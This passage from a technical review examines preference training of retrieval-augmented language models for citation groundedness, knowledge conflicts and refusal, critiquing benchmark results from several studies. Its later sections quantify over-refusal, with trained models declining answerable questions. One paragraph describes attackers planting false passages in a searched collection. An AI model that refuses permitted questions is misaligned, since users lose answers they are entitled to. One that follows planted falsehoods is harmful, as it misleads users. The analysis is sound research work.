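The control arms give a rough estimate of how much extra training on good answers contributes. In Cao and Wang's study, more SFT raised the citation score by about 9 to 11 points for every model. That is 26% of DPO's gain for Llama-3.1-8B, 31% for Mistral-Nemo, 46% for Qwen-2.5-7B and 61% for Phi-3.5-mini. In SelfCite's experiment on HotpotQA, the share is 58%. A comparison without such an arm, as Trust-Align's may be, could therefore overstate how much preference learning adds to SFT. But in APO and PA-RAG, more SFT lowered citation F1 on ASQA, so extra training alone cannot explain the gains from preference optimization there.

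The amount of training differed between SFT and DPO even in Cao and Wang's experiment. They trained the SFT arm on 4,000 answers, one for each training example, and the DPO arm on all 32,000, in about 16,000 pairs. With equal batch sizes, DPO made about four times as many updates. A third arm, trained with SFT on the better answer from every pair, would have shown how much this difference mattered.

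More preference data is not always better, however. Chuang and colleagues trained SimPO on four amounts of data and measured citation F1 on HotpotQA:

| Training examples | Citation F1 | Average citation length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None (LongCite-8B) | 64.1 | 83.5 |
| 1,000 | 65.7 | 90.1 |
| 2,000 | 71.5 | 105.7 |
| 4,000 | 70.3 | 134.1 |
| 8,000 | 64.4 | 195.2 |

The SFT model scored 68.4, so SimPO did better with 2,000 or 4,000 examples and worse with 1,000 or 8,000. Chuang and colleagues attribute the decline to SimPO's lack of a reference model, which lets the trained model drift and pick up biases in the preference pairs, such as longer citations. They report only one SFT run, and a search over data sizes might have improved that model too. The published 3.1-point gap is therefore between a tuned SimPO model and an SFT model that may not have been tuned.

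Training again, instead on 2,000 fresh pairs generated with the updated model, continued to improve F1 over three rounds, though most of the gain came in the first. Fresh pairs correct the model's current mistakes, while a larger fixed set keeps correcting old ones.

### Closeness to the scoring metric

DPO may also do better because its training signal is close to the metric. In the studies by Wu and colleagues and Cao and Wang, the same checker labelled citations for training and scored them in the evaluation. The SFT arms also benefited, because they were trained on preferred answers that had passed the checker. But a preference loss also pushes the model away from whatever the checker scored lower, so it probably fits the checker's scores more closely, including its errors.

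The size of the gains is consistent with this. DPO's largest lead over SFT, 26 points, comes from Cao and Wang's study, where the same checker picked the better answer in each pair and graded the trained model. Their citation score also uses only one cited source for each statement and does not penalize unnecessary citations, which makes it easier to raise than citation F1.

The two studies with separate scorers found smaller or less consistent leads. With GPT-4o as the judge, SimPO was 3.1 points ahead of SFT on HotpotQA. With TRUE as the judge and a different model screening the pairs, APO was 9.8 points ahead on ASQA and 7.3 behind on ELI5. These three results come from single runs on models of 8 and 13 billion parameters, and none of the five studies trained a larger model. They suggest that preference training often improves citations more than further SFT on the same answers would,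 probably by a few points. They also suggest that an independent judge is unlikely to find the 12- to 26-point leads that Cao and Wang reported for the three larger models in their study.

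## Does training for groundedness make a model trust its sources too much?

Citation scores reward a statement that matches its source, even when the source is wrong. A model that learns to match its sources more closely may therefore repeat more of their mistakes. How much this reduces accuracy depends on how often the retrieved context is wrong but the model's parametric knowledge (what it stores in its weights) is right.

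### What following the passage costs

Suppose a developer tests a model on 100 questions and records, for each one, whether the retrieved passage contains the right answer and whether the model would answer correctly from memory.

| | Good retrieval | Poor retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 60 | 40 |
| Only the passage right | 20 | 10 |
| Only memory right | 10 | 30 |
| Neither right | 10 | 20 |
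| **Score if the model always follows the passage** | 80 | 50 |
| **Score if it always answers from memory** | 70 | 70 |
| **Score if it always picks the right one** | 90 | 80 |

With good retrieval, a model that always follows the passage scores ten points higher than it would from memory. With poor retrieval, it scores 50, which is lower than it would score without search. Perfect arbitration, which means always choosing the passage or memory according to which is right, scores higher than either strategy in both cases.

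Models make mistakes when they arbitrate between a passage and their own memory. Suppose a model follows the passage on 70% of the questions where only the passage is right, and its memory on 40% of those where only memory is right. It scores 60 + 14 + 4 = 78 with good retrieval, which is worse than blind following, and 40 + 7 + 12 = 59 with poor retrieval, which is better. Arbitration beats blind following only if the model gains more correct answers by using its memory than it loses by rejecting correct passages.

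When only the model's memory is right, the passage may be off-topic, like passage C about Saturn's rings, or it may state a wrong answer, like passage B about Jupiter's 92 moons. A model can recognize an off-topic passage just by reading it. To reject a wrong answer, it needs another source, a date that suggests the passage is outdated, or good reason to trust its memory. If 20 of the 30 memory-only questions under poor retrieval have off-topic passages, a model that uses its memory only when the passage contains no answer scores 70. Some developers would rather the model refuse those 20 questions.

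Yan, Liu and Ling (2025), in *RPO*, counted how often retrieval and the model's memory were right for LLaMA-2-7B on PopQA, a collection of questions about both famous and obscure subjects. Both were right on 15.8% of questions, only retrieval on 35.5%, only memory on 6.4%, and neither on 42.3%. Always following the passages would score 51.3%, and choosing the correct source whenever there is one would score 57.7%. For a small model that knows little about the subject, choosing between sources can therefore add only 6.4 points. A model that knows more will have a larger memory-only share, so it will lose more points by always following the passages.

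### Context-DPO: pairs that prefer a false answer

A knowledge conflict arises when the retrieved context and the model's memory give different answers. In *Context-DPO*, Bi, Huang and colleagues (2024) used preference pairs to train models to follow the context in such conflicts, a property called context-faithfulness. To test it, they built ConFiQA, a benchmark whose passages contain deliberately false facts.

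ConFiQA draws on 30,295 facts from the database Wikidata about popular Wikipedia entries, chosen so that the models would probably know the truth. For example, GPT-4 wrote a description of about 100 words mentioning that the film *Gully Boy* comes from India, and software then replaced "India" with "United States of America" throughout. The dataset contains 6,000 single-hop questions, each about one altered fact, and two sets of 6,000 questions that require a chain of two to four facts. In one of these sets a single fact in each chain is false, and in the other every fact is.

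An answer that repeats the planted fact counts as "faithful", and one that gives the real fact counts as "stubborn". In every preference pair, the passage is false and the preferred answer repeats it, so the loss favours repeating false passages. For a question about the currency of the country where *Gully Boy* was made, the preferred answer reasons from the United States to the dollar, and the rejected answer reasons from India to the rupee. Both answers use the same sentence templates, so they differ almost entirely in the names. DPO therefore mainly trains the choice between the planted name and the real one, much as it trains the choice of passage in citation-only pairs.

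Before any training, LLaMA-2-7B gave the planted answer to 61.5% of single-hop questions and GPT-4o to only 12.1%. Bi and colleagues conclude that context-faithfulness tends to decline as models become larger and better trained. These figures could also mean that stronger models are better at spotting false statements, and some of the passages show signs of having been altered. The altered description of *Gully Boy* still mentions Mumbai, and the phrase "Set in the streets" has become "Set United States of America the streets", probably because the software treated "in" as India's country code.

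The table shows the share of single-hop questions on which each model gave the planted answer, then the share on which it gave the real one.

| Model | Original | Prompt only | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 61.5 / 25.6 | 77.3 / 13.3 | 63.2 / 25.2 | 92.3 / 3.3 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 35.8 / 44.3 | 32.7 / 30.3 | 36.9 / 42.2 | 69.7 / 12.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 39.3 / 40.5 | 60.3 / 20.0 | 39.4 / 40.1 | 78.6 / 11.0 |
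| Qwen2-7B | 24.0 / 43.3 | 58.0 / 20.3 | 24.8 / 42.7 | 74.3 / 11.6 |

DPO had by far the largest effect. It tripled Qwen2-7B's rate of following the passage, from 24.0% to 74.3%. The published improvement of 280% for this model is the average of the relative gains on the three sets. The largest of these gains was on the set where every fact is false, where the score rose from 10.0 to 54.9.

The effect carried over to Natural Questions, although none of the preference pairs came from it. With altered passages from that dataset, Qwen2-7B gave the planted answer 54.8% of the time before DPO and 92.5% after.

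The prompt in the table presents the passage as something that Bob said and asks for the answer "in Bob's opinion". With Qwen2-7B, it achieved about two-thirds of the gain from DPO on ConFiQA and about 85% on Natural Questions. Much of the model's apparent resistance to the passage may therefore come from an ambiguous question. A model could reasonably take "Where was *Gully Boy* made?" as a question about the film, but it can only take the version about Bob as a question about the passage. However, the prompt did not help LLaMA-3-8B, whose rate of planted answers fell slightly.

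### Was the SFT baseline a fair comparison?

Bi and colleagues also fine-tuned each model on the faithful answers alone (SFT). This raised the planted-answer rate on single-hop questions by only 0.1 to 1.7 points. The rate for Qwen2-7B reached 24.8%, 49.5 points lower than with DPO. They conclude that SFT cannot teach a model to follow the context in general, but that DPO can because it compares answers.

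Such a small change is suspicious. SFT raises the probability of the planted name at the expense of other names. When two answers differ in a single name, SFT and DPO push in the same direction, so SFT on thousands of such examples should have had some visible effect. SFT hardly changed any of the four models, which suggests that they hardly trained in this arm. The paper describes the format of the SFT data but doesn't give the learning rate or number of passes. It plots the loss during DPO training but not during SFT.

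SFT can teach something close to this behaviour. In *Establishing Knowledge Preference in Language Models*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on a few thousand synthetic examples, with no rejected answers. On a test that asks the model to assume an altered fact, its F1 score was 89.4, compared with 28.5 for a Mistral model with only general instruction training. The setting is easier because the false fact comes from the user and not from a passage. Even so, the result makes it unlikely that SFT has almost no effect on whether a model follows a premise it knows to be false.

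DPO may well beat a properly tuned SFT model here, as it usually did for citations, but the 49.5-point gap probably greatly overstates its advantage.

### The claim that the training does no harm

To check for side effects, Bi and colleagues tested the trained models on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, without passages. Average scores changed by no more than about a point. Mistral-7B lost 2.0 points on one of the three measures, and Qwen2-7B gained 0.1. They argue from this that the gain in context-faithfulness is "decoupled" from factual ability, and they recommend that developers make such training standard practice.

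The test shows that DPO left the models' factual knowledge largely intact. But it includes no retrieved passages, so it cannot show whether a model will use that knowledge when a passage contradicts it.

ConFiQA's results show that training for groundedness can make a model rely too much on its sources, if the second number in each cell of the table is read as a measure of accuracy. Qwen2-7B gave the true answer to 43.3% of single-hop questions before DPO and to 11.6% after it. On Natural Questions with altered passages, the share of LLaMA-3-8B's responses that contained the true answer fell from 69.5% to 8.5%, because the model followed the passages even though its weights still encoded the facts.

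This is a worst case because every passage is false. The same training might prevent many errors when passages are accurate, but ConFiQA cannot measure that benefit. Bi and colleagues acknowledge that they have not extensively validated the method in typical RAG settings. In the invented example, their recommendation would hold in the good-retrieval column but not in the poor-retrieval one.

A model that has learned to accept the passage whenever it contradicts memory has also lost one of its defences against attackers. Someone who can add pages to the collection that a system searches can deliberately create the conditions of ConFiQA with a fluent passage that states a false answer to a question they expect users to ask.

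### RPO: preferring whichever answer is correct

Yan and colleagues start from the opposite concern, that models rely too much on retrieved text. This need not contradict the results on ConFiQA, which asks about famous subjects that models know well. Models are likely to rely more on retrieved text when they know less about the subject.

Retrieval Preference Optimization (RPO) has the model answer each training question twice, with and without the retrieved passages, and keeps the question only if exactly one answer is correct. If the model was wrong from memory but right with the passages, RPO prefers the answer based on the passages, provided that they contain it. If the passages led the model away from a correct answer, RPO prefers the answer from memory. Context-DPO always prefers the answer based on the passage, whereas RPO prefers the one that matches the reference answer.

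The two answers come from different inputs, but the constant Z(x) drops out of the DPO loss only when both answers in a pair respond to the same input. If only one input includes the passages, two different constants remain and the loss becomes impractical to compute. Developers avoid this by putting the passages in the input for both answers, as if the model had written its memory-based answer after reading them.

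According to Yan and colleagues, this biases DPO toward the passages. Suppose the search returns only passage B, and the frozen reference model gives "Jupiter" a probability of 0.60 and "Saturn" 0.01. Training has to shift the odds 60-fold before "Saturn" becomes the more likely answer, while the reference model keeps the weights near their starting point.

How serious this bias is depends on β. A 60-fold shift corresponds to a gap of 4.1 between the log-ratios. With β at 0.1, the margin at that point is 0.41 and the pair still has a weight of 0.40, down from 0.50 at the start, so DPO keeps updating strongly on it. With β at 1, the margin is 4.1 and the weight is only 0.016, so training on the pair nearly stops just as the two answers draw level. A smaller β would therefore reduce the bias.

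RPO's own remedy is an extra term in the loss:

RPO loss = −log σ(β · (Δ(y⁺) − Δ(y⁻)) ± (β / |D|) · Δ(D))

D is the retrieved text, |D| is its length in tokens, and Δ(D) is the log of the ratio of the trained model's probability of that text to the reference model's, given only the question. The sign is plus when the answer from the passages is correct and minus when the answer from memory is correct. Training therefore makes useful passages more probable for their question and misleading ones less probable. The term does not contain the answer, so it can improve answers only indirectly, because the model uses the same weights to predict passages and to write answers.

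The table shows the accuracy of LLaMA-2-7B. All the training questions came from Natural Questions. The last column covers PopQA questions for which all the retrieved information was incorrect.

| Training | PopQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | PopQA, wrong passages only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8 | 22.0 | 52.5 | 18.6 |
| SFT | 51.3 | 36.0 | 54.3 | 19.5 |
| SFT, then DPO | 53.6 | 43.5 | 51.7 | 19.3 |
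| SFT, then RPO | 55.8 | 45.3 | 57.6 | 23.5 |

On PopQA, DPO improved accuracy with ordinary retrieval and did not reduce it when the passages were wrong (19.3%, compared with 18.6% for the original model). Preference training therefore does not always make a model more likely to accept false passages. In some of the training pairs here, the preferred answer came from the model's memory, which is never the case in Context-DPO.

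When the retrieved passages were wrong, RPO was 4.9 points more accurate than the original model, though it still failed on more than three-quarters of these questions. It beat DPO on them by 4.2 points. If these are the same 48.7% of PopQA questions on which the team earlier counted retrieval as wrong, that lead would account for about 2.0 points of RPO's 2.2-point overall lead over DPO. The extra term therefore seems to help where Yan and colleagues intended.

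Memory alone cannot explain LLaMA-2-7B's score of 18.6% on the questions with wrong passages, because by the same count it could answer only about 13% of them from memory. Some of those passages probably contained useful hints, or asking the model directly underestimated what it had memorized.

The choice of training questions also mattered. SFT on all questions, including those without a conflict, lowered accuracy on PopQA to 46.9%, while SFT on only questions with a conflict raised it to 51.3%. With LLaMA-3-8B, RPO raised accuracy on PopQA from 59.0% to 65.4%, slightly above the 65.0% reached by InstructRAG, an instruction-tuning method. RPO's lead was larger on TriviaQA, where it reached 74.4% and InstructRAG reached 65.1%.

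### KnowPO: arbitration by relevance

*KnowPO* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) instead trains the model to give the answer in the retrieved documents if there is one, even if it is false, and otherwise to answer from memory.

They built their data from SQuAD 2.0, a reading comprehension dataset in which people marked whether each document answers its question. Every input has four documents. In a conflicting context, one document contains an answer that differs from the model's own, and the other three contain none. They took the conflicting answer from the real document or asked GPT-4 for a plausible false one. An irrelevant context has two documents on a related subject and two on unrelated subjects.

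The rejected answers show two opposite errors. In "contextual ignorance", the model answers from memory although a document contains an answer. In "contextual overinclusion", it uses an unsuitable word from the documents. GPT-4 generated the overinclusion errors by picking plausible but wrong words from the text. The team also rewrote answers to balance their lengths and adjusted the proportions of the different pairs, since too many of one kind would push the model toward one behaviour.

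In one of their examples, the question is who the Democratic candidate was in the 2024 US presidential election, and the model's memorized answer is Joe Biden. When a document reports that Biden withdrew and Kamala Harris became the presumed nominee, the preferred answer is Harris. When the documents discuss only the 1968 election, the preferred answer is Biden, and choosing Hubert Humphrey from the text counts as an error. In this second case the training rewards an outdated answer, though it is the best this model can give without a useful document.

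Zhang and colleagues report that KnowPO beats earlier methods for handling knowledge conflicts by over 37%. But their definition counts a model as correct when it repeats a false answer from a document, so a model can follow the rule more often without giving more true answers. For memory-only questions, KnowPO can help when the passage is off topic but not when it states a falsehood. If only passage B were available for the question about moons, a model following the rule would still answer "Jupiter".

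### Methods without preference pairs

Zhou and colleagues fine-tune models to always rank the user's instructions above the retrieved context, and the context above memory. They concede in a footnote that memory may be more reliable when the retrieved text is flawed. They assume that retrieval is generally helpful, arguing that RAG would otherwise be unnecessary. But a source can be generally helpful and still be wrong in a recognizable minority of cases. In the good-retrieval example, search adds ten points over memory alone, and arbitrating between the two would add ten more.

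In *ParamMute*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025) change a model's internal computation to make it rely more on the passage. They found that some feed-forward layers, which researchers associate with stored facts, were more active when answers contradicted the passage than when they agreed with it. ParamMute reduces the activity of these layers. It then trains the model with a loss that applies until the passage raises the probability of the correct answer by a set margin.

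ParamMute's own test, CoFaithfulQA, consists of 7,318 naturally occurring conflicts in which the passage is accurate and the model's memory is wrong. ParamMute improved context-faithfulness by an average of 6.17% on this test and by 54.63% on ConFiQA, where the passages are false. The larger gain therefore came where following the passage means repeating an error. CoFaithfulQA leaves out cases in which the model's memory is right and the passage is wrong. ConFiQA consists largely of such cases but counts a true answer from memory as a failure, so neither test measures the harm done by the suppression.

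In *SPARK*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) added a small gate to each of the same layers. For every token, the gate calculates a number between 0 and 2 and multiplies the output of the feed-forward component by it. A value below 1 reduces the influence of stored knowledge, and a value above 1 increases it. The team froze the rest of the model and trained the gates by reinforcement learning, rewarding the expected answer and the required format.

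The training data include some examples where the model should use the passage and others where it should answer from memory. The team asked the model each question five times without documents and kept the questions to which it gave the same answer at least three times. If that answer was wrong, they added a passage containing the correct one to the training input. If it was right, they added a retrieved passage that resembled the question but did not include the answer, and rewarded the model for answering from memory. For Qwen3-8B, this produced 7,216 examples where the model should use the passage and 7,049 where it should answer from memory.

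The table gives the model's F1 score for overlap with the expected answer, averaged over the six test collections.

| Which source is right | Original Qwen3-8B | With SPARK |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 84.8 | 85.5 |
| Only the passage | 66.1 | 66.1 |
| Only memory | 40.5 | 52.0 |

SPARK gained 11.5 points when only the model's memory was right and lost nothing when only the passage was right. If these scores were the share of correct answers, SPARK would gain about 1.6 points in the invented example with good retrieval and 3.7 with poor retrieval. On the standard versions of the six collections, where retrieval is useful, the average score rose from 75.1 to 75.9.

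The 11.5 points may not measure resistance to false statements. The "wrong" passages in this test lack the right answer but don't necessarily state a wrong one, so a model could improve just by noticing that a passage doesn't answer the question. The results on ConFiQA support this reading. Its passages do state falsehoods, and SPARK repeated them more often. Exact matches with the planted answer rose from 27.2% to 28.6% on single-hop questions and from 21.3% to 30.3% on chains with one false fact. Li, Huang and colleagues count these increases as successes because ConFiQA rewards following the passage. But together, the two sets of results fit a model that has learned to judge whether a passage is relevant, as KnowPO's rule requires, and not whether it is true.

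The same experiment gives further reason to doubt the SFT baseline for Context-DPO. An SFT version of Qwen3-8B gave the planted answer to only 12.6% of single-hop questions, less than half the original rate. SFT can evidently change this rate by much more than a point or two, although here it lowered it.

### When an answer should follow the document

Strict grounding is right when the user wants to know what a document says, even if the document is mistaken, as when someone asks for the notice period in a contract or a summary of a report. It is also right when a question begins "Suppose that". As a statement about the altered passage, "According to this review, *Gully Boy* is American" meets the criterion of Rashkin and colleagues.

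Strict grounding also does little harm when the model could not know the answer, as with private records or events after its training. The memory-only share is then close to zero, and the main danger is that the model sticks to outdated knowledge, as in the Biden example. Context-DPO's training could be useful in such a system if outsiders cannot add documents to the collection.

The balance changes when a user asks a factual question and the system searches the open web. If the user asks which planet has the most moons, faithfully repeating an old news story is a bad answer. A better answer would report the source accurately and warn that the count may be out of date: "A story from February 2023 puts Jupiter ahead with 92 moons (B), but later discoveries may have changed this."

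None of the preference pairs in Context-DPO, RPO or KnowPO has an answer like this as the preferred response, because each pair requires the model to choose one of two competing answers. It would not gain on citation scores either, because the second half of the sentence goes beyond passage B. An attribution checker would probably reject the whole statement, while "Jupiter has the most moons (B)" would pass.

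Developers could make the preferred answer depend on the user's question. Each preference pair includes the user's instruction, so the same two answers can appear in two pairs with opposite labels. For "Which country does this passage say *Gully Boy* comes from?", the preferred answer would be the United States, and for "Where was *Gully Boy* made?", it would be India. Such pairs would teach the model to distinguish questions about a document from questions about the world, which a fixed preference for either source cannot do.

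## Does the trained model refuse too often?

Suppose the search for the moons question returns only passage C, about Saturn's rings. "Saturn has the most moons" is then true but ungrounded, and any other answer would be ungrounded too. The only fully grounded reply is to decline and say that the documents don't contain the answer. Training for groundedness therefore has to include preference pairs that show the model when to refuse.

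Trust-Align trains models to refuse with a fixed apology, which is the preferred response whenever the documents support no answer. Roughly 6,500 of its 19,000 pairs are of this kind. Because these pairs all raise the probability of the same sentence, a model could learn from them just to apologize more often. Only pairs in which the apology is the rejected response to an answerable question counteract this.

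### What counts as an answerable question

Song and colleagues call a question answerable if some of the retrieved documents entail at least one claim in the reference answer. To label the ASQA and QAMPARI test questions, software first searches the documents for the words of the reference answer. If it finds them, the attribution checker TRUE checks whether the document supports that answer to the question. For example, one question asks how many state parks Virginia has, and the reference answer is 38. The retrieved document mentions 38 miles of the Appalachian Trail, so TRUE rejects the match and the question counts as unanswerable.

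TRUE changes many labels. With word matching alone, 779 of the 948 ASQA questions count as answerable, compared with 610 when TRUE also checks the matches. Half of the 338 ASQA questions labelled unanswerable therefore come with documents that contain the reference answer word for word. On QAMPARI, the number of answerable questions falls from 586 to 295. Some of these matches are coincidences like the 38 miles, but others may be mistakes by TRUE. Word matching can also miss a correct answer. If a document said "thirty-eight state parks", the software would find no match and never run TRUE.

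If the checker misses a supporting passage while labeling the training data, the apology becomes the preferred response, and the rejected one may be a correct answer with a correct citation. DPO then makes the model more likely to apologize when the documents do contain the answer. If the checker wrongly marks an answer as supported, the preferred response cites a document that doesn't back it up.

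### The refusal score

The refusal score is the mean of two F1 scores, one for answering and one for refusing. For answering, precision is the share of the model's answers that went to answerable questions, and recall is the share of answerable questions that it answered. The F1 for refusing applies the same two measures to refusals and unanswerable questions.

A model that answers every ASQA question has an answering precision of 610/948, or 64.35%, and a recall of 100%. It never refuses, so its F1 for refusing is 0:

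Answering F1 = 2 × 0.6435 × 1 / (0.6435 + 1) = 0.7831

Refusal score = (78.31 + 0) / 2 = 39.15

A model that refuses every question has a refusing precision of 338/948, or 35.65%, and a recall of 100%:

Refusing F1 = 2 × 0.3565 × 1 / (0.3565 + 1) = 0.5257

Refusal score = (0 + 52.57) / 2 = 26.28

These values depend on the test set. On ELI5, where only 207 of 1,000 questions are answerable, always refusing scores 44.23 and always answering scores 17.15. A more useful comparison is a model that answers the right number of questions but picks them at random. Its refusal score would be 50 on any test set. On ASQA, for example, this is the average of an answering F1 of 64.35 and a refusing F1 of 35.65.

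### Answering everything and answering too little

Without training, how often models refuse depends heavily on the prompt. LLaMA-3-8B answered 89.7% of ASQA questions with an ordinary prompt, but only 1.5% when the prompt told it to apologize if the documents didn't contain an answer.

Preference training without unanswerable questions pushes models to answer everything. When Song and colleagues removed these questions from the training data and retrained LLaMA-2-7B and LLaMA-3-8B, both models answered all 948 ASQA questions and scored 39.15 for refusal. Without unanswerable questions, refusals could appear in the training pairs only as rejected responses, so training did not reward refusing.

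When the training data included unanswerable questions, both models again refused some questions. Although 64.3% of ASQA questions are answerable, LLaMA-3-8B answered well under that share.

The answered ratio alone does not show whether a model refused the right questions. The table gives the number of each kind of error on ASQA, calculated from Song and colleagues' published recall figures.

| Model | Answered ratio | Answerable questions refused (of 610) | Unanswerable questions answered (of 338) | Refusal score |
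|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini, prompt only | 63.2% | 216 | 205 | 52.0 |
| LLaMA-2-7B, SFT | 80.2% | 64 | 214 | 63.4 |
| LLaMA-2-7B, DPO | 65.3% | 142 | 151 | 66.1 |
| LLaMA-3-8B, SFT | 69.0% | 121 | 165 | 66.1 |
| LLaMA-3-8B, DPO | 56.4% | 194 | 119 | 65.5 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B, SFT | 63.8% | 160 | 155 | 63.9 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B, DPO | 41.7% | 303 | 88 | 58.6 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B, SFT | 68.0% | 129 | 164 | 65.5 |
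| LLaMA-3.2-3B, DPO | 77.8% | 67 | 195 | 66.4 |

With only a prompt, Phi-3.5-mini answered almost exactly the right share of questions, but its refusal score was barely above chance because it answered 65% of the answerable questions and 61% of the unanswerable ones. LLaMA-2-7B after DPO also came within a percentage point of the right share, because it refused 142 questions it should have answered and answered 151 it should have refused. It was better calibrated than Phi with a prompt, but it still refused nearly a quarter of the questions it should have answered.

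Song and colleagues regard the lower answered ratio after preference training as a good sign, because it suggests that models attempt fewer questions for which they lack information. Their detailed results only partly support this. Seven of the nine models answered fewer ASQA questions after DPO than after SFT, adding 933 refusals in total, of which 534 (57%) were for answerable questions. If the models had picked the extra refusals at random from the questions they answered after SFT, about 72% would have been for answerable questions, so DPO did somewhat better than chance.

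For LLaMA-3-8B, DPO prevented 46 unsupported answers but also 73 supported ones. This is worthwhile only if an unsupported answer does at least 1.6 times as much harm as a needless refusal, which could well be true for medical advice but is less likely for trivia.

Over-refusal was worse on some other test sets. On ELI5, 20.7% of questions are answerable, but LLaMA-3.2-1B answered only 9.6% of questions after DPO. Its refusal score of 59.35 implies that it answered only 47 of the 207 answerable questions, along with 49 unanswerable ones. After SFT it had answered 20.5% of questions, close to the answerable share, but its refusal score at that stage implies that only 88 of those 205 answers were to answerable questions.

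ExpertQA was not part of the training data, and 31.4% of its questions are answerable. After DPO, LLaMA-3.2-3B answered 7.2% of all its questions, and the model's refusal score implies that these included about 128 of the 682 answerable ones. The same model answered too many questions on two of the three datasets it had trained on. It answered 77.8% on ASQA and 48.2% on QAMPARI, where 29.5% are answerable. On the third, ELI5, it answered slightly too few, at 17.5%. The model had evidently not learned a general rule for judging whether the evidence is sufficient. Eight of the nine trained models answered a smaller share of ExpertQA than is answerable, so unfamiliar questions seem to make refusals more likely.

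The overall Trust-Score can rise despite such a loss. LLaMA-3.2-3B's F1 for correctness on ExpertQA fell from 33.5 with prompting to 11.7 after training, yet its Trust-Score rose from 41.0 to 49.0. Its citation F1, which covers only the questions the model answers, had doubled to 78.4.

The conclusion about refusals also depends on how the test questions are labelled. With TRUE's labels, LLaMA-3-8B's refusal score on ASQA was 65.5 after DPO, against 55.6 for the untrained model with an ordinary prompt. With word matching alone, the trained model scored lower, at 57.6 against 64.5. The order also reversed on QAMPARI. Song and colleagues write that the overall trends are the same under both sets of labels, and the trained model keeps a higher Trust-Score, but with word matching it loses its advantage at choosing which questions to refuse.

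### Refusing what the model knows

"Unanswerable" here means that the documents lack the answer, even if the model knows it. To find out how often models answer such questions anyway, Song and colleagues measure correct answers that can only have come from parametric knowledge. For each answered question, they calculate the share of the response's claims that match a reference answer but don't appear in the documents, then average these shares over the answered questions. If a model has only passage C and replies "Saturn, with 274", both claims count and the share is 100%. If it replies "Jupiter, with 92", the share is 0%, although this answer also came from memory.

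On ASQA, the average was 12.7% for GPT-4 and 13.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both with a prompt that asked for refusals, and 8.7% for LLaMA-3-8B after DPO. The gap doesn't show that the trained model relied less on memory, because a model that knows less has fewer correct answers to recall. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the measure also misses cases in which a model answers from memory and the documents happen to agree.

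Song and colleagues' analysis of wrong answers avoids the first problem. On QAMPARI, they checked whether the wrong items in each list appeared anywhere in the documents. The share that did not was 10.7% for GPT-4 and 27.8% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For LLaMA-3-8B, it fell from 15.6% with a prompt to 4.4% after DPO, although the prompted model answered only 39 of the 1,000 questions. The researchers caution that wrong items found in the documents could still come from either memory or misreading.

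Song and colleagues restrict their method to tasks that require complete grounding, in which every claim must come from the documents. They note that in many applications the model is expected to add its own knowledge. In those applications, some refusals that Trust-Align rewards would be mistakes.

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, define over-refusal in a way that fits these applications. They ask a model each question repeatedly without documents. If it usually answers correctly, it should also answer when given documents. Over-refusal is the share of such questions that it refuses when given documents.

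With no documents, Qwen-2.5-7B refused none of the questions it knew. With ten irrelevant documents, it refused 35.5% of them, and with one relevant document and nine irrelevant ones, it again refused none. Under Trust-Align's definition, all the refusals with ten irrelevant documents would be correct. A model with a low over-refusal rate in one of these papers could therefore have a poor refusal score in the other.

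### Training on both kinds of error

Zhou and colleagues then tried to correct the balance with supervised fine-tuning. One method, R-tuning, trained the model on questions without documents and set the target answer to "I don't know" for every question the model got wrong. This made over-refusal much worse, at 67.8% with ten irrelevant documents. A second method included irrelevant documents in the training inputs and set the target to the correct answer if the model knew it and a refusal otherwise. Over-refusal fell to 27.0%, and the share of responses that were correct answers or proper refusals rose from 29.0% to 62.0%.

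But the second method also made the model refuse 23.0% of questions when one of its ten documents was relevant, compared with none before training. Adding training examples with relevant documents removed these refusals, but the model then refused only 8.6% of the questions it should have refused when all the documents were irrelevant.

*Divide-Then-Align* (Sun, Xie and colleagues, 2025) uses DPO for the same problem. It sorts training questions by whether the model can answer them from memory and whether it can answer them from the retrieved passages. The preferred response is a refusal only when the model can do neither.

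| Version | Answerable questions answered correctly | Should-refuse questions refused | Refusals that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT and DPO | 63.7% | 65.0% | 61.7% |
| SFT only | 38.8% | 78.6% | 43.1% |
| DPO only | 54.6% | 3.5% | 76.6% |
| No training questions that both sources fail on | 73.3% | 0% | 0% |

Here the SFT model over-refused and DPO corrected it, whereas in Trust-Align DPO usually made models refuse more. The effect of preference training on refusals therefore depends on the starting model and on which responses the pairs reject. As in the Trust-Align ablation, the model in the last row stopped refusing when the data contained no questions that called for a refusal.

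*Divide-Then-Align* also tested narrower rules for deciding which questions to refuse. Overall accuracy was 58.9% when the rule considered only the passages, as Trust-Align's does, and 45.8% when it considered only the model's memory, compared with 64.1% for the full rule, which considers both. The passage-only model refused more questions and answered fewer correctly. However, the comparison favours the full rule because the test counts a refusal as correct only when both sources fail.

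Results from Coman and colleagues' reward models suggest that a modest share of refusals in the training data can teach a model both when to refuse and when to answer. The refusal is the preferred response in about 10% of their 5,000 pairs. When the documents were insufficient, the trained models chose the refusal far more often than general reward models did. They still preferred the answer in 92% to 93% of cases with sufficient documents. Judging two finished responses is easier than deciding whether to answer, so a model that writes the answers may need more examples.

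### When the documents cover part of the question

Trust-Align counts a question with four expected answers as answerable even if the documents contain only one of them. Coman and colleagues do nearly the opposite, counting a question as unanswerable if any passage that contributed to its reference answer has no matching document. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, also treat partial coverage as insufficient when judging whether a model should have answered. The same question and documents could therefore produce a pair that prefers an answer in one dataset and a refusal in another.

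Instead of either choice, the reader would probably want the supported part and a note about what is missing. Trust-Align's preferred responses contain either claims or the apology, so they don't train the model to combine the two. The combination would also lower citation recall. In "Saturn has the most moons (A). The passages don't give Jupiter's current total," the second sentence has no citation, so recall is 50%, and deleting that useful warning would raise it to 100%.

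In *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, Mohammadi (2026) wrote five three-part questions on subjects such as immigration and university admissions, gave models reference material that covered one, two or all three parts, and scored each part of their replies separately. Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims about 71% of the uncovered parts, and Llama 3.1 8B did so for 90%. Both models almost never withheld an answer that the material contained.

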